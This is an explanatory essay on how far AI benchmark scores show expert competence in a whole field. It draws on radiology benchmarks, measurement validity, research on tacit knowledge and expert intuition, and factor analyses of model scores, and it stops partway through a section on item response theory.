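# Benchmark Scores and Expert Judgement: What AI Evaluations Show About Expertise in a Whole Field

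## Benchmarks, expert judgement and the step from one to the other

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence systems can do. Its main instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. As of December 2026, the best systems match or beat human specialists on many benchmarks in fields including medicine, law, mathematics and programming. Some people conclude that these systems have an expert's competence in the field as a whole. Researchers disagree about how far the scores support that conclusion, which covers abilities that most of the tests leave out, such as deciding what to do when the evidence is thin.

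### A radiologist's exam and a radiologist's job

Radiology illustrates the difference well because part of the work, studying an image and naming a disease, already resembles an exam. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) turned that part into a benchmark in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 cases from a collection of difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from several institutions. Each case had to have one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image. They excluded cases with a broad differential diagnosis, meaning that many diseases could explain the image. Human readers and AI models each gave a single diagnosis per image, and the models' instructions forbade any explanation or statement of uncertainty.

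On Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and the best AI model at the time, GPT-5, scored 30%. Within about three months, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 57%, above the trainees' average (*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

Radiologists spend a minority of their time on diagnosis, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and diagnosis in a hospital includes the ambiguous cases that the selectors removed. Faced with an unclear image, a radiologist can ask for an older scan, telephone the surgeon, suggest waiting, or report that the image is inconclusive. RadLE allowed none of these responses. The restriction was reasonable, since the scorers needed a single right answer to mark against, but it means that the 83% and the 57% both measure performance on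 only part of the job.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a broader test from the same laboratory in 2026. Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists read 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". A confident answer earned full points if correct and lost as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. A reader who answered every case with full confidence and was right half the time would therefore score zero. On raw accuracy, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, came nearly level with the radiologists. On the confidence-weighted score, the radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, earned 758. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, a successor to the model it had in that test, so the size of the gap may already be out of date,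 but the results still show that a change in the scoring rule can separate readers with nearly equal accuracy.

### What a benchmark consists of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is the ability that interests the researcher, the task is what the system has to do, and the metric is the rule that turns answers into a score. The review's example is GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer grade-school word problems, and its metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the one in the key.

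GSM8K problems are checkable tasks, which means that somebody, often with a program, can mark the result right or wrong quickly and cheaply. Benchmark builders have good reason to like such tasks. Besides the low cost of marking, two laboratories get the same score from the same answers, and nobody has to trust a grader's opinion.

The reference standard is whatever the scorer marks answers against. It may be a key, a later outcome such as a biopsy result, or the opinion of experts. The standard is easy to find in arithmetic, but in medicine people have to construct it. For *Ran Score* (2026), a method of scoring machine-written radiology reports, six thoracic radiologists each labelled 450 reports for 21 findings without conferring. The team kept a label if at least four of the six agreed, and left out uncertain cases. This is a careful way to make a key, but it removes the cases in which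 a radiologist's judgement would have mattered most.

Claims about expert performance also need an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists who attempt the same tasks under stated conditions. Those conditions matter as much as the score. The RadLE baseline came from four people and had a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 90%. A system may beat a baseline because it is better at the task, or because the experts had to work without something they normally rely on, such as a colleague's second opinion.

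Test questions, or close copies of them, may also be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Large models train on enormous collections of text and images from the internet, and outsiders usually cannot inspect these collections. Datta and colleagues ran reverse image searches and found no copies of their cases in public datasets, which makes contamination less likely but does not rule it out.

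### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists met the underlying problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or conscientiousness directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces the point to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that a test needs this kind of validation whenever people read it as a measure of something they cannot measure directly. Three terms from that tradition recur in work on AI:

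- **Construct validity** is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that the test is said to measure.
- **Content validity** is the degree to which the tasks cover all the important parts of that ability; *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) contrasts full coverage with "only an easily measurable subset".
- **Predictive validity** is the degree to which the score forecasts later performance outside the test.

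A radiology benchmark with good content validity would include unclear cases. If it also had good predictive validity, the readers who scored highest would later make the fewest serious mistakes in a hospital.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, author of a new book on benchmarks, thinks benchmarking rests on weak foundations. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and regards them as broken but repairable. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains the phrase. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test questions locked away. They instead put them on the internet and competed on them for years, which should have made the results worthless. Yet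 the rankings held up, and a model that beat another on one image benchmark generally beat it on others.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* cites a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order barely changed. A claim that a model is as good as a radiologist is therefore less secure than a claim that it is better than another model, because it compares the model's score with a person's, and the scores changed much more than the order did.

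Hardt also doubts that rankings are still stable in the era of language models. Training data now differ between models in ways outsiders cannot see, and he compares a contaminated model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test so that all are equally prepared. He has less of a solution for evaluators running out of ways to test systems more capable than themselves. Using one model to grade another introduces the grader's biases. When the new model is at least as good as the grader, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of trusted human labels would.

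### Judgement, discernment and tacit pattern recognition

People who doubt that scores capture expertise usually have one of three distinct abilities in mind. A radiologist uses all three in a working week.

Judgement is choosing what to do or believe when rules and evidence do not settle the matter. Suppose a CT scan shows a small spot in a lung that could be a scar or an early tumour. A biopsy carries risks, but waiting three months for another scan gives a tumour time to grow. The radiologist has to recommend something, and the best recommendation depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes. RadLE 2.0 tests one part of judgement, the decision whether to commit to an answer.

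Discernment is the ability to tell better work from worse without an answer key. Radiologists increasingly need it to supervise machines. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. He argues that the radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the tool missed, because people and machines make different mistakes. But the radiologist must recognise which of the tool's readings to overrule, typically without being given the reasons for them.

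Tacit pattern recognition is seeing from experience what kind of case one faces, without being able to list the cues. It is a form of what the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins called tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully state. For example, radiologists who glimpse a mammogram can tell abnormal from normal at better than chance. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, found that this ability extends to earlier images of women whose cancer appeared only later. Untrained viewers stay at chance however long they look, according to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*. Expert intuition should still be tested too. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* reports that when 39 radiologists rated the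 same half-second images twice, only 13 reached the minimum standard of consistency with themselves.

Under these definitions, a machine could have these abilities. A neural network that classifies images well without giving reasons is arguably already doing tacit pattern recognition. Whether a given system has judgement or discernment in a given field is an empirical question, and a test that does not require them cannot answer it.

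### Breadth and depth

A test has breadth when it covers many topics once each. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. A test has depth when it follows one case through choices, surprises and consequences. In a deep version of the lung example, the reader would choose the next investigation, get a result that did not fit their original idea, decide which of the two to distrust, and then deal with the consequences.

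Difficulty is separate from depth. The RadLE cases are too hard for most trainees, but each needs only a one-line answer. Questions on a broad test are independent, so one mistake loses one mark. In a deep case, an early choice determines what information comes later, and someone who settles on the wrong idea in the first hour may never order the test that would have corrected it. A person or system that rarely notices its own mistakes could therefore be right on 95% of separate questions and still handle long cases badly.

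Current systems are very strong on breadth. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's model Darwin achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Harrison.ai says its radiology model passed the short-case exam used to certify British radiologists (Axis Imaging News, *Harrison.ai Unveils Radiology AI Model*).

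AI systems also do well on some tests that examine a problem in depth. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of clinicians and works through a difficult case step by step. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The result does not show what a specialist in each disease would have scored, and accuracy can only be measured on cases with a known diagnosis. Even so, it is evidence against the view that AI only outperforms people on isolated questions.

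### The inference in steps

The reasoning from benchmark scores to expertise has a simple form:

1. The system scores at expert level on these tasks.
2. These tasks represent the field.
3. So the system has expert competence in the field.

Most public argument is about step 1, and for many benchmarks that argument is settled. Step 2 matters more. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) used a Sesame Street book to illustrate the problem. In the book, Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms contain odd selections of objects, and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argued that a finite benchmark cannot represent general ability, just as the museum cannot represent the whole world.

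Taken literally, this argument would count against every exam, since every exam is a sample, and medical boards license doctors on the strength of samples. A sample supports a conclusion about the whole when the missing part resembles the part included. The builders of many benchmarks choose tasks because they are checkable, and the tasks that call for judgement are often the hardest to check, so the missing tasks probably differ in how much judgement they require. Better tests can shrink that difference. One researcher in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* even sees a golden age of benchmarking, because there is more for benchmarks to reveal about more capable models, though benchmarks may answer a smaller share of the questions people now have about AI.

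Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different steps. In the table, "research taste" means judgement about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

| Kind of evidence | Step | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Exams with altered questions | 1 | Whether a high score survives when the familiar wording or answer changes |
| Studies of human experts | 2 | What expertise contains, and so what the tasks would have to cover |
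| Professional projects graded by experts | 2 | Whether skill on short questions carries over to complete pieces of work |
| Measures of task length | 2 | Whether success holds up as the work gets longer |
| Tests of research taste | 2 | Whether systems choose well where no key exists in advance |
| Trials in which people work with AI | 3 | Whether decisions and results improve in use |
| Landmark results | 3 | Whether a system has achieved something that experts in the field could not |

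Findings of different kinds can each be true without together supporting a broader conclusion. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary findings about legal research. In the first, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In the second, lawyers who review drafts from a search-based legal tool catch 99% of the invented citations. Both findings could be true and a fifth of the reviewed memos could still be seriously defective, because the tool overlooked a controlling precedent (a case that decides the issue) in one request out of five. Neither study would reveal these omissions, since the benchmark never tested searching and the reviewers looked only for false citations.

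Reynolds also concludes that a law firm can sample its own requests, count the defects in its finished memos, and use the results to justify using the tool for that work, whether or not the underlying model has general legal ability. This evidence does not depend on step 2, and it supports a narrower conclusion than step 3. Anyone who wants to draw the broad conclusion still has to show that the tasks represent the field, which requires an account of what experts in the field do, including what they cannot put into words.

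## What studies of human experts show about tacit judgement

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out an acquaintance in a crowd, but hardly anyone can describe the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth that they recognise. Polanyi thought that all knowledge, including scientific knowledge, rests partly on tacit knowledge like this. If he was right, a list of everything experts can state leaves out part of what they know, and so does a test based on that list.

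Researchers have studied tacit knowledge by observing experts when they try to pass it on, when they have only seconds to look, and when they have no time to deliberate, because asking experts to describe it is not enough.

### Knowledge that did not travel on paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Anyone who had built one before could build the simplest version in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the design as it spread to seven British laboratories, interviewing their members and later the North Americans they had learned from. The case suited him because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory's laser worked.

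Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on somebody from it. Attempts after a visit often failed too, because the hosts did not know which features mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

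Collins did not conclude that written instructions could never be enough. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

Some of the missing knowledge was missing because people kept it back. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and one scientist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins later made room for this in a division of tacit knowledge into three kinds:

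- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but do not, because of how they stand to one another. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body. The business blog Commoncog gives the examples of a tennis backhand and riding a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book on the subject, explains that for Collins it is located in society and individuals feed on it. The unwritten rules for using a language are an example.

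Relational knowledge stops being tacit once somebody writes it down, and a model can then learn it like any other written knowledge. Somatic knowledge matters a great deal in surgery and much less in tax law. Collective knowledge is hard to measure with a fixed test because it changes with the community, so an answer specialists would have accepted five years ago may seem naive to them now.

### Talking like a specialist and doing the work

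In the mid-1990s Collins began a long study of gravitational-wave physicists. By the end of the decade he was arguing technical points with them, although he was not a physicist and could not have done their experiments. He called this ability interactional expertise, as opposed to contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work itself.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a person can come to understand a practice fully by spending enough time talking with its practitioners. The boldest version of their claim, the "strong interactional hypothesis", is that in any test that uses language alone, someone who has only talked about a field can in principle do as well as someone who works in it. If that is true, a written exam cannot distinguish between the two, and a pass is evidence only of interactional expertise.

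Collins and Evans looked for the limits of the hypothesis using imitation games, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. They did not really believe the hypothesis when they began testing blind people, and were surprised to find no limit even there. They still call it a conjecture, because it is hard to show that a person who passed had learned from talk alone.

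The hypothesis only partly undermines written tests. A high score on questions about lasers is weak evidence that a system could get one working. But Collins and Evans also hold that understanding gained from talk can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, so a written test may still capture real judgement. The gap between talking about the work and doing it also narrows in fields where the work is itself written, such as programming, where the test can be to write a program.

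### What chess masters see

Chess let psychologists study expert perception under controlled conditions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players think. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters started with better moves, while weaker players spent their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters also did clearly better on a memory task, rebuilding a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

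Chase and Simon repeated the task with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Some positions came from real games, and the experimenters made others by scattering the same pieces at random. With real middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the amateur eight and the beginner four. With the random positions, skill made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real ones.

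The master therefore did not have a better general memory. Chase and Simon explained his advantage by chunking. Short-term memory holds only about five items for anyone, but a master's items are familiar groups of four or five pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Remembering particular games does not explain the result either. In another set of nine positions, the master recognised the games that four came from, but he recalled those positions hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%).

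Three players are a very small sample, and later work has corrected one of the findings. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) collected 45 studies from chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts remembered even scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 when adjusted for weak results that had probably gone unpublished. This fits the chunking explanation, since a scrambled board still contains a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and stronger players know more groups.

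The chess results also matter for expert baselines, because experts do best when the material has the structure of real cases. A benchmark that breaks a case into isolated facts may remove the structure that experts recognise, and so make them look worse than they are.

### Deciding without comparing options

Fire commanders seldom have time to list their options, score each one and pick the best, as textbook decision theory prescribes. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each commander described a difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewers then built a timeline of the incident and marked every point where the commander could have acted differently, which gave 156 decision points in total.

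The commanders rarely felt that they had decided anything. At 127 of the 156 decision points, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. They weighed options against each other at only 18.

Klein called the process recognition-primed decision making. The commander recognises the kind of fire, and a typical response comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in this building. He goes ahead if it seems to work, and tries to adjust it if he sees a flaw. He turns to another option only if the adjustment fails.

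Recognition also includes noticing that a case does not fit. A firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and oddly quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

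When the commanders lacked relevant experience, they made decisions more in the way textbooks describe. At an oil pumping station fire that lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen, they deliberated, usually in groups, at eight of 22 decision points. In all the other incidents combined, they deliberated at ten of 134.

The evidence has several weaknesses. It comes from people's memories of dramatic events, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternative options themselves. They had no formal check on whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. They were also studying how commanders decide, so they did not score whether the decisions were right, and some were wrong.

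### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein spent his showing how well it can work. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that they agreed on most of what mattered, including two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

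1. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues.
2. The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Both conditions follow from treating intuition as recognition, because people cannot recognise a pattern that does not exist or that they never had a chance to learn.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can learn to recognise infections because infections produce early signs, and blood tests later show whether a nurse's suspicion was right. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could spot dangerous infections before the tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a set of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues later became the basis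 of a training programme for new nurses. Experts can therefore sometimes be helped to explain knowledge that they cannot state when first asked.

Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Traders can therefore learn very little from the feedback they get every day.

Auditors tend to be good with "hard" data such as unpaid customer bills but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. One likely reason is that an auditor who misses a fraud may never find out. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. That complicates any comparison between AI and "an expert in the whole field", because the human expert is probably uneven too.

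Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them. Each case must have made him more confident. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence is generally a poor guide because a skilled intuition and a lucky guess feel the same.

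### Simple formulas and inconsistent experts

Psychologists have doubted expert judgement since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts with simple statistical formulas. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes ranged from success at college to violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every study.

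A much larger review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, covered 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinician did better in eight. Kahneman and Klein warn against reading this as proof that clinicians are incompetent. Most of the outcomes were hard for anyone to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too. The studies also did not find cases in which clinicians had missed a strong cue that the formula used.

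Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he worked out a formula that imitated how that person weighed the test scores, then tested both on new cases. The formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician. It used no information the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, while the clinician's weights varied. The radiologists who gave different ratings to the same mammogram on different occasions were inconsistent in the same way.

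Experts also disagree, and more knowledge does not always settle the disagreement. Collins and Evans reproduce part of an argument from 2000 about LIGO, the American gravitational-wave project, between two people who both knew the results from its 40-metre prototype. Barry Barish, the project's director, thought the prototype had already shown that noise could be kept low enough, and that the rest was engineering. Bob Spero, a physicist who had become unhappy with the project, thought it needed more basic research on noise before anyone could build the four-kilometre detectors with confidence.

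Expert judgement is an imperfect standard for AI, because a system that disagrees with experts may be wrong or may be avoiding their mistakes. These are hardest to tell apart when there is no outcome to check against. In most of the settings Klein's school studies, researchers identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues, so the standard is itself an expert judgement. Test designers must also decide how to score answers when experts disagree.

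### Rules, examples and Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI would fail because expertise is partly tacit. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, AI researchers mostly tried to program intelligence as explicit rules. Dreyfus objected that a rule is useless until somebody recognises that it applies. A programmer can add a second rule for when to apply the first, but the second rule has the same problem, so at some point a person has to recognise the situation without a rule. He thought that people rely on rules as beginners and mostly stop using them as they become experts.

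Klein and colleagues interviewed firefighters and looked for rules that a complete novice could have followed safely in any context, but found none. One obvious rule is to get out if the roof is about to collapse. It is correct but nearly useless to a novice, because the skill lies in knowing that the roof is about to collapse.

Dreyfus also thought computers could not be intelligent because they have no bodies. Collins disagreed, pointing to Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth and yet spoke fluently. Collins thought the real obstacle was social, since a computer could not grow up in a community and absorb its language. The fluency of today's language models is hard to reconcile with that view, at least if conversation is the test.

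In 2014 the economist David Autor named the practical difficulty Polanyi's paradox. Programmers cannot write down a procedure that nobody can state, so he expected work that depends on judgement and common sense to resist automation. The standard reply is that a learning system can pick up the pattern from examples without being given the procedure, much as a child learns to tell dogs from cats. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned what makes a good Go position from large numbers of games rather than from a written description, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

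The reply rebuts the general claim that machines cannot do what people cannot explain. Chess research also weakens Dreyfus's position. He believed that experts see only wholes, which implies that they should have no advantage on scrambled boards, but Sala and Gobet found that they do have one.

But Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and a program can play as many games as its owners can pay for, so Go meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as anything could. Many professions offer much less to learn from. For example, no one recorded how quiet the burning house was until an interviewer asked. Machines may need less regularity than people do, since Meehl's formulas used cues too weak for clinicians to apply reliably. But machines still need examples that contain the cues, and a way to tell good decisions from bad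 ones.

### Judgements that are hard to test

Test designers need the same two things, which is why some kinds of tacit judgement rarely appear in benchmarks:

- **Choosing the problem.** A test normally supplies the problem, so the choice is over before the test begins. Scoring the choice would mean knowing how the rejected problems would have turned out. Expert opinion at the time can mislead as well: the inventors of the TEA laser went ahead despite assurances that it could not possibly work. This choice is one part of research taste.
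- **Noticing that something is off.** Asking "is anything wrong here?" gives away much of the answer. A fair test has to hide a few odd cases among many ordinary ones, which makes it long and expensive. Describing the case in words can also spoil it, because a writer who mentions that the burning house was quiet has already done the noticing.
- **Weighing relevance.** Whoever writes a test case decides which facts go in, and usually leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. The writer may also be wrong about which those are. One TEA laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people at the time thought insignificant, so a written summary would probably have omitted it.
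- **Knowing when to stop.** Most tests end at a fixed point or when the answer goes in. In real work, the right moment depends on what more effort would cost and what it would bring, and nobody observes the second of these after stopping. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Another month might have fixed it or been wasted.
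- **Telling good from excellent.** Many people can separate competent work from bad work, but fewer can rank the very best, so there are few qualified markers and little to check them against. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker grandmasters could appreciate Bobby Fischer's ideas once someone led them through the moves, though they could not find them alone. In science the confirmation may take years. The first journal to receive the TEA laser paper rejected it after a referee found it not particularly interesting.

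## Why scores on separate tasks can overstate competence in a field

When benchmark builders leave out work that is hard to mark, the effect on a system's score depends on how well it would have done on that work. Suppose a field consists of 100 equally important tasks, and a benchmark includes only the 40 that are easy to mark. A model that succeeds on 38 of those 40 and on 30 of the other 60 scores 95% on the benchmark but succeeds on 68% of the tasks in the field.

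These figures are invented, and the gap depends on them. It equals the share of work left out multiplied by the difference between the success rates on tested and untested tasks. Here that is 0.6 times 45 points, or 27 points. If the model managed 80% of the untested tasks, its field-wide figure would be 86%, and at 95% there would be no gap, however narrow the benchmark.

The ranking of a model and an expert can also reverse when all of the field's tasks are counted. An expert who succeeds on 90% of the checkable tasks and 75% of the rest scores lower than this model on the benchmark, but higher across the field, by 81% to 68%.

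### What benchmarks contain

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how much benchmarks leave out. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a small language model cut them to 522. Then 29 specialists read these, kept 445, and answered the same questions about each article they kept.

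| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Used exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Used human ratings, at least in part | 13.0% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Exact matching works only for questions with one correct answer in one correct form, which excludes most advice, plans and designs. Reusing existing problems for convenience narrows the choice of tasks further. Some benchmarks take problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on these problems does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

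When a second specialist read 46 of the review's articles, the two readers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without going through a conference, and everything after 2024, so it misses newer tests built from professional work. The review counts what benchmarks contain and doesn't measure how well models do on tasks missing from those benchmarks.

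### Predicting untested skill

Exams for people are useful because those who do well on them tend to do well at the parts of the job the exams don't test.

How well an exam score predicts an untested skill depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose a candidate scores two standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly the top 2%. The best simple prediction of their standing on the untested skill is their exam standing multiplied by the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 gives a prediction of 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, or about the top 5%, while a correlation of 0.4 gives 0.8 standard deviations, or about the top 21%. The second prediction is also much less certain, because the exam accounts for only 16% of the variation in the untested skill, compared with 64% in the first case.

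An employer may know from experience that the correlation between exam scores and practical skill is 0.8 in human candidates, but it may be different in AI models. People usually learn the exam material and the practical skill together. A trainee radiologist who can name rare diseases has also spent years looking at scans with colleagues, while a model may have learned the names from text alone.

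*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a few good questions can establish whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in a small number of predictable ways. A model could misunderstand the concept in other ways and still answer those questions correctly.

Both arguments are reasons to expect weaker correlations in models. But researchers have measured the correlations between skills that already have tests, and found them to be very strong.

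### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Factor analysis estimates how much of such a pattern could come from a few hidden quantities. To apply it to AI, researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If one number per model reproduces most of the variation that the benchmarks share, there is a strong general factor.

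By this measure, AI models' scores on different tests are more closely correlated than people's. In human tests, the leading dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as within a category (0.79).

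The pattern extends to tests meant to resemble paid work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of which stand in for professional work or for tasks that require several steps with software tools. Under the rule Zhu fixed in advance, these four did not form a factor of their own. A simple average of a model's other eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation in a paid-work score Zhu had held back. The eleven included the other three paid-work benchmarks, so the result does not show how well exam scores alone would have predicted it. It is still good evidence that models' skill on exams and their skill on more practical tests are more closely linked than a sceptic might expect.

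However, correlations among models show how the models rank against each other, not how well they do the work. If every model scored 30 points lower on the untested work than on the benchmark, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. The best model on the benchmark would also be the best at the work, but it might still be much worse than a specialist.

The range of models in the sample also inflates the correlations. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Epoch AI makes the same point about benchmarks with sparse data over long periods, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the general factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 complete sets of scores, the drop could not be distinguished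 from no change.

Some evidence suggests that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the leading dimension's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. But the later group had only four models, and the share was 79% in Zhu's much larger sample from 2026.

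The general factor is clearly weaker outside tests of knowledge and problem solving. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, covering behaviours such as refusing dangerous requests and giving truthful answers. A single factor accounted for only 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, and the analysis needed three factors. A general factor found in one set of tests therefore need not extend to a different kind of test, and nobody has yet run such an analysis on a broad set of tests of professional judgement.

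### Separating ability from size

Larger models do better on almost everything, so the general factor may partly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 models whose sizes are public. The scores came from 19 sets of short problems, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them.

An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and larger models scored higher on it. The average correlation between the problem sets was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from size alone, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average fell to 0.48. Size explains part of the pattern, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one problem set still tend to do well on the others.

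Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, separates three influences on a score. Size affects a small number of abilities, the abilities affect the scores, and each problem set has its own error term. The error term absorbs things like awkward wording or a fussy answer format, so that the analysis does not mistake them for ability. The link between ability and score is an S-shaped curve from psychology's item response theory:

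expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

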